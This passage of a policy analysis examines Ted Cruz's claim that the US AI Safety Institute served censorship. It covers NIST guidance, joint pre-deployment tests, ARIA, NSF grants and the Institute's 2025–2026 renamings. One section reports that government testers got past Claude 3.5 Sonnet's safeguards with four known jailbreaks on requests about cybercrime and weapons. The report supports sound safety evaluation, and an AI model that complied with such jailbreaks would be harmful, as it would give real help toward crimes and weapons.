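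US AISI's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1, was much narrower. It cites the clause that triggered reporting and deals with people who deliberately use a model to harm public safety or national security. Its examples are weapons, cyberattacks, sexual images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent. The Institute did not name bias or misinformation in the scope. It set out seven objectives for developers, such as measuring the risk of misuse before releasing a model and protecting the model from theft, and added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on hacking.

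AI 800-1 still leaves two points open. The Institute referred readers to the Profile for other risks. It also wrote that outside platforms hosting AI-made material could be "a potential source of misuse", and suggested that they share information with developers and others. Readers who remember that CISA forwarded reports to social media companies might want to know what that information would be. But the document was only a draft. US AISI (2025) released this version on January 15 with comments due by March 15, and Trump revoked Biden's order five days after the release.

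### Whether voluntary guidance can coerce

A company can feel pressure to follow guidance that it is legally free to ignore. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suggested in *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) that developers who adopted the Profile's practices might be able to use this as a defense if a regulator or private opponent accused them of negligence, bias or infringing intellectual property.

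A company that ignored the Profile would lack that defense, and an opposing lawyer could ask why it had done so. Cautious managers might therefore train a chatbot to avoid offensive jokes without any contact from officials. The pressure would have grown if agencies had made parts of NIST's framework mandatory for critical infrastructure, as the order contemplated, or if more states had written the framework into law.

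Government can influence speech this way, but this is not jawboning. To show jawboning, Cruz would need something like a message from NIST asking a developer to change an answer, or a developer's account of a threat. In his letter to RAND, he invited people with inside knowledge to contact his office. His committee later printed letters from Meta and Google about CISA, but it does not appear to have produced a comparable account from an AI developer about NIST.

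The lack of evidence is not conclusive, because a company might keep such a request quiet. But the Profile also had little time to do much damage, since NIST published it less than six months before Biden left office.

OpenAI has described its testing agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary. It wrote this after the American institute had become CAISI, so it was not defending itself against Biden's officials, though it still had reason to want good relations with the government.

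### The Institute's tests

In 2024, the Institute published tests of two new commercial models that it had carried out with its British counterpart. The first, in November, was of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the testers examined the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and then the strength of its safeguards.

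Most of the testing had nothing to do with speech. Claude solved 32.5% of the Institute's 40 hacking challenges, slightly fewer than the best comparison model. It did worse than human experts on most of the biology questions, though with software tools it beat them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences.

A safeguard test is different, because somebody has to decide which requests a model should refuse. In the tests described in the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the Institute's staff used HarmBench, a public collection of requests covering a broad range of harms, but took only the categories on cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and illegal activities. They then tried four known "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. With each one, at least half the answers scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for helpfulness.

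A high score under the grading instructions meant that the model had given useful help with a harmful request. An essay that hedged or gave "both sides" could score no more than 2. That limit might alarm a reader who had heard Cruz's charge, but it did not mean that the Institute was rewarding developers whose models took sides.

The British testers also used a private set of requests for help with crimes, and consulted the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, about the wording. The requests concerned suicide and violence, fraud, and illegal sales. Cruz worried about foreign influence, and he could fairly ask why a British ministry had any part in a joint test of an American chatbot.

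Both institutes admitted that what counts as a harmful request "is often subjective" and varies between the United States and Britain. That supports Cruz's general point that safety tests involve judgments about content. The institutes also warned readers not to treat the results as a judgment of whether Claude was fit for release.

In December US AISI and UK AISI published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, which covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development but not safeguards. It reports that the National Security Agency and CISA lent the Institute experts. Cruz accuses CISA of policing speech, but here its experts helped with hacking tests, which are much closer to its main job. The model solved 45% of the 40 hacking challenges, including three in cryptography that no comparison model had solved.

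That autumn, the Institute also worked with British and Singaporean testers to evaluate Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They used standard benchmarks, including one in fourteen languages, and the aim was mainly to learn how to run tests together, according to NIST.

None of these published tests scored a model's political opinions. The Institute may have run others that it kept private, but Cruz has offered no evidence of a political test.

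### ARIA

Cruz's committee made more of ARIA, which NIST's AI Innovation Lab ran separately from the Institute. The pilot was a good deal tamer than the test for "speech harms" that the committee described. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, set out three scenarios:

- TV Spoilers, in which a chatbot had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot;
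- Meal Planner, in which it had to suggest food that suited a user's diet and allergies;
- Pathfinder, in which it had to give accurate travel information, even if the user had the facts wrong.

NIST checked each chatbot in three ways. Automated scripts tested whether it could do the job, red-teamers tried to make it break the scenario's rules, and ordinary users chatted with it. Trained assessors then judged the conversations.

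The committee could rightly reply that the scenarios stood in for more serious risks. The plot spoilers represented private data or dangerous information, and the meal planner was a way to study whether a system serves some groups worse than others. Schwartz and colleagues wrote that NIST could apply the resulting methods to similar real-world situations. In Pathfinder, assessors had to decide whether an answer was true. That is easy when a chatbot says a flight from Los Angeles to Sydney takes three hours, but the method would be far more contentious if NIST applied it to claims about elections.

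So ARIA might have grown into something Cruz had reason to fear, but the pilot did not score political opinions or hateful speech. The plan also undercuts the committee's claim that the administration "required" some companies to take part. Schwartz and colleagues invited anyone who was interested and could follow the rules, and described ARIA as research that was "not for reporting, oversight or certification purposes". Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that only five organizations took part, with seven AI applications between them.

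### The misinformation grants

Cruz's evidence about research money comes from two lists. He announced the first in 2023, when his staff counted more than 105 NSF grants for research on misinformation, worth over $66 million. NSF awarded them between 2021 and 2023, so nearly all must predate the AI Executive Order.

Most of the Senate Commerce Committee's examples were about answering false claims, not removing them. The University of Wisconsin received $5 million for a dashboard to help officials spot misinformation and correct it. Georgia Tech received $120,008 for a program to write replies for social media users. A reply adds speech and leaves the original post in place, though people may reasonably object to paying for this work, especially if they distrust the fact-checkers involved.

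The University of Oklahoma's grant supports Cruz much better. According to his staff, it paid for software that officials at agencies such as the CDC could use to notify social media companies of misinformation, which is close to the practice at issue in *Murthy v. Missouri*. The grant was the smallest of the examples, at $16,014, but it casts doubt on a denial by NSF director Sethuraman Panchanathan. He had said that NSF did not regulate content or work with anyone who did, and added, "We are not in the business of controlling content." His claim that NSF did not regulate content itself is easier to defend than his claim that it did not work with anyone who did.

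### The $2.05 billion database

The second list is much longer. In October 2024 Cruz published a report on 3,483 NSF grants, worth more than $2.05 billion, that he said promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "neo-Marxist" ideas. The Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Investigation Reveals How Biden-Harris Diverted Billions from Scientific Research* lists the categories as status, social justice, gender, race and environmental justice. Neither AI safety nor misinformation is among them. He released the full database in early 2025, with the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF*.

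Cruz's staff used a computer program to search more than 32,000 project descriptions for 699 words and phrases, according to Carr and Manto's *In War Against DEI in Science, Researchers See Collateral Damage*. The staff tried to allow for words with several meanings, but individually reviewed only the grants worth more than $1 million.

Some of the results fit Cruz's description, such as a $99,791 grant meant to disrupt "racialized privilege" in science classrooms. Others were plainly errors. ProPublica used an OpenAI model to look for "woke" themes in all the descriptions, and its reporters then read many of the full summaries, especially those in which the model had found none.

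The reporters found that the search had flagged a $470,000 study of how mint plants evolved, apparently because of the words "diversify" and "female". It had also flagged a device to treat severe bleeding, probably for "victims" and "trauma", and a sensor for infectious diseases whose description used "POC" to mean "point of care". Because the reporters were looking for errors, their examples show that the search made mistakes but not how often.

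ProPublica also found that some of the language blamed on Biden predates his presidency. Congress has long required NSF to support groups that are underrepresented in science, and applicants often mention them for that reason. An anthropologist's grant to study floods in Houston may be on the list because it includes standard wording that NSF wrote during Trump's first term. The same wording appears in more than two dozen other flagged grants.

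Cruz told Carr and Manto that if researchers could reasonably remove the DEI part of a worthwhile project, the rest should continue. That is a sensible answer for a project like the mint study, but in giving it Cruz concedes that a project's inclusion in the database is little evidence of whether the research is good.

The database contains even less about AI. Its largest grant, of more than $29 million, went to a supercomputing center at the University of Illinois that supplies computing power for AI research. The proposal did link a lack of diversity to "embedded biases" in AI systems. The center's director, William Gropp, said he did not know exactly why the committee had flagged it. He suggested that one reason might be its aim to provide computing power to minority-serving institutions and to states that had received less research money, many of them Republican-leaning.

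## How the charge affected the AI Safety Institute

Because no law had created the Institute, a new president could close it without asking Congress. The Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill by Maria Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, would have written the Institute into law. Cruz fought the bill when the Senate Commerce Committee took it up on July 31, 2024.

### The 2024 bill

Cruz told the committee that the bill would make permanent "a radical AI Safety Institute run by White House political officials" and people from big technology companies, according to MeriTalk. He also complained that NIST's guidance on generative AI treated misinformation, environmental impacts and historical bias as risks.

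Cruz offered several amendments to cut back the AI Executive Order, without success, but the committee accepted his amendment on race and sex. According to MeriTalk, it would have required the White House science office to tell agencies not to include in their AI policies the idea that people of one race or sex are naturally better than others, or that America is racist or sexist at its core.

The wording quoted by Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, went much further. It would have required the president to prohibit any federal action, rule or guidance stating that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should "conduct disparate impact or equity assessments". A disparate impact assessment checks whether a system gives worse results to one group, such as Black mortgage applicants, even if nobody intended it to.

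The amendment text that Transformer quoted restricts federal agencies, not chatbots. IT Brew, a trade publication, reported that the amendment would also have barred generative AI from promoting the idea that certain people are racist, but IT Brew may have misread the text. Such a ban would have been a federal rule about what chatbots may say, which is what Cruz accused Biden of wanting.

Democrats had the majority on the committee but let the amendment through on a voice vote. A committee spokesperson said Cantwell accepted it "knowing there will be many opportunities to fix the legislation", and that she had not wanted to give Cruz a platform for "divisive rhetoric" or let him slow the committee down.

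Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, was much more alarmed. He wrote that the amendment would destroy Cantwell's bill and "guts" the AI Executive Order and the White House budget office's guidance on AI. He was right about the parts on bias, but nothing in the quoted wording would have stopped the Institute from testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A Republican could fairly reply that Congress is entitled to decide what agencies tell companies about equity, since those agencies answer to it.

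The committee then approved the amended bill by voice vote, so there is no record of how each senator voted. The same day, it approved the CREATE AI Act 19 to 7 in a roll call vote (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The Institute's bill had Republican sponsors besides Young, including Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Roger Wicker of Mississippi. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed it that week, which fits Cruz's complaint that big AI companies welcomed the new bureaucracy.

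The full Senate never voted on the bill, and it died when that Congress ended in January 2025. Cruz's opposition probably hurt its chances, because a single senator can block the quick procedure the Senate uses to pass most minor bills. But most bills that get through committee fail, and this one had only five months left. Its failure left the Institute without protection when Trump took office.

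### Who else made the charge

Several Republicans made this argument, and Cruz was not the first. In February 2024 a House Judiciary subcommittee published an interim report on NSF grants for AI tools that it said could censor online speech "at scale". In December it published another report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, according to *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, from the office of Rep. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican who sat on the subcommittee.

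The February report was about using AI to police social media. Cruz's letter to RAND that September was mostly about officials policing AI itself, which became the subject of the House's December report. Cruz may have influenced the House, or both may have been developing a complaint already common among Republicans.

The Republican platform committed Trump to repealing Biden's order about two months before Cruz wrote to RAND. The platform, adopted in July 2024, called the order "dangerous" and said it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Trump's revocation of the order on his first day in office can therefore be explained without Cruz.

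In March 2025 the conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom filed a records request for Institute documents containing words such as "misinformation", "disinformation" and "harmful bias" (ADF, 2025). The request covered January 2023 to the day Biden left office.

### From "safety" to "innovation"

After Trump revoked the order, the Institute came close to losing much of its staff. Elizabeth Kelly announced in February 2025 that she was leaving, and the administration did not invite the Institute's staff to that month's international AI summit in Paris. Vice President JD Vance said at the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute* reports that he also said AI should be free from "ideological bias".

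The Institute then faced the threat of mass firings. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) explains that the administration was dismissing probationary employees across the government, and that most of the Institute's staff were on probation because the Institute was so new. That made the Institute an easy target, regardless of what anyone thought about its view of free speech.

Axios (2025) reported that the cuts had not come by early March, partly because members of Congress had pushed back. Elon Musk was leading the government's cost-cutting effort, and his AI company, xAI, had signed an agreement to work with the Institute.

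The accusation of political bias had a clearer effect on the Institute's outside researchers. Trump's January order on AI had called for systems free from "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas". In early March, NIST sent members of the Institute's consortium a new research agreement with instructions to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. NIST had asked for expertise in "responsible AI" when it invited members to join in 2023. By April, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) was reporting tension over the directive at the agency, which had long guarded its apolitical reputation.

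Dropping "AI fairness" is close to what Cruz wanted, but also dropping "AI safety" goes further. In its later report on CISA, his committee asked for limits on the renamed Institute's involvement with speech but not on its security work.

Britain made a similar change without Cruz's involvement. Days after the Paris summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer work on bias or the spread of disinformation, according to Fortune (2025). The British government had its own reasons, which may have included wanting good relations with Trump.

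On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* quotes a statement in which he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The announcement's title, listed on the Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page, describes the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

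Lutnick's June statement is the closest the administration came to adopting Cruz's charge against the Institute, though Lutnick named no one the Institute had censored. Cruz wrote almost the same phrase about social media four months later, in October, so he may have taken it from Lutnick. At his confirmation hearing in January, however, Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI.

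The Center's work changed little despite the new name. It would still test models for dangerous capabilities, make voluntary agreements with companies, and write security guidance. FedScoop described its main role as "more or less the same". It would have been odd for the administration to keep the tests if it really believed they were a system of censorship. More likely, officials disliked the word "safety" and the guidance on bias but found the tests useful.

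### The Action Plan and "woke AI"

The best evidence that Cruz's complaints reached federal policy is *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on July 23, 2025. It told the Commerce Department to revise NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Almost exactly a year earlier, Cruz had picked out misinformation, bias and environmental impacts when he attacked NIST's guidance at the committee meeting. He had made the argument early and in some detail, but other Republicans disliked the same subjects, so the White House may not have gotten the list from him.

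Removing these words from a government document does not censor anyone, because the government may decide what its own guidance covers. The order that Trump signed the same day, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, raises a harder question. It directed agencies to buy only large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that are ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes being historically accurate and admitting uncertainty. The order gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological "dogmas".

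This gives the government a say in how models answer political questions, because officials have to decide which answers are neutral. It therefore invites the same objection Cruz made to Biden's policy. A company that wants federal contracts probably won't build a separate model for the government, so changes made to please officials could also affect the answers everyone else gets.

The administration answered in the order itself that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", but had a duty not to spend public money on models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Developers could still sell any model to other customers. The order also let companies meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing their models' instructions and test results.

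Buying software is different from regulating it. The government has to choose its software somehow, and a chatbot that misstates history is a bad purchase. But Cruz had not accepted that distinction when Biden was president. In his letter to the Future of Privacy Forum, three months before Trump's order, he listed White House purchasing rules as one way NIST's voluntary guidance could gain legal force. By that reasoning, purchasing rules can spread right-wing ideas through AI as well as left-wing ones.

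Cruz does not appear to have objected to Trump's order. In September 2025 he announced an AI framework and a bill, the SANDBOX Act, meant to help developers use AI in new ways that outdated federal rules hinder. He took the idea from the Action Plan, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). The framework also called for action against impersonation scams and AI-generated sexual images of children.

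### Testing Chinese models for censorship

The Action Plan also directed CAISI to run a plainly political test, studying Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publishing the results where appropriate. The Institute had published nothing similar under Biden.

There is a good case for the test. The Chinese government requires its companies to censor, and an American business might want to know whether a cheap Chinese model gives false answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Publishing the result does not stop anyone from using the model. But the test requires federal employees to judge which political answers are propaganda, and CAISI could use a similar method on an American model.

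By the summer of 2026 the Center had reportedly stopped publishing these results. Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick about this in an August letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked whether the Center would keep testing Chinese models for "disinformation, misinformation, propaganda". Cruz had treated two of those three words as signs of a censorship agenda.

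Khanna also cited reports that the Center had taken down documents about its testing agreements with companies and had been blocked from publishing assessments of models. In July, however, the Center and its British counterpart released a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a new Chinese model. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

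### A new name and a move toward the White House

CAISI had trouble keeping a director in 2026. In April the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Khanna wrote that many people attributed his removal to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, though Khanna's letter also cites reports that the White House had pushed him out. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting director.

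By October the Center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The Center had also begun to move out of the Commerce Department's control. Three of its senior officials were to move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

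*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the Center still had no permanent director in early November and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain gives its institute. Some critics feared the White House would alter or suppress findings that embarrassed AI companies. Others thought being closer to Trump might bring the Center more influence and money.

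None of this appears to be a result of Cruz's charge. The reported reasons are a grudge against Anthropic and a struggle between the White House and the Commerce Department. In 2024, Cruz objected to an Institute "run by White House political officials". That was an exaggeration, since the Institute was part of NIST, but the move has brought his description much closer to the truth.

### Cruz and the AI Safety Board

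In 2024 Cruz told his committee that AI's existential dangers were "all theoretical". By September 2026 he was writing an AI safety bill. He posted that month that he was working with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Senate majority leader John Thune on catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats" (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

A few days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and override state AI laws. If this was the draft Cruz was negotiating, he was considering giving the government far more power over developers than Biden's order had claimed.

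Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety stalled. On September 29 Cruz said there was no agreement with Democrats yet and that his committee could not take up a bill until after the November election. "I'm frustrated by that," he said (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

That same day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which fails if one senator objects. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, gives its name as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. It would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with powers that the Institute never had:

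- it could set enforceable technical standards and security controls for developers;
- developers of the most advanced models would have to give it access at least 45 days before release;
- they would have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and he talked about the race with China. He said Congress should not write AI laws "hastily or in a closed manner".

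Cruz's objections, as Roll Call reported them, were about who would hold the board's power, how states would fit in and how fast the Senate was moving. He also said he shared the concerns about AI safety. Roll Call reports no argument about censorship, though Cruz may have made one in a part of the speech it left out, and his wish for judges fits his old suspicion of officials with too much discretion. Still, the censorship argument would have been much stronger against this board, which had the power to enforce its standards, than it ever was against Biden's Institute.
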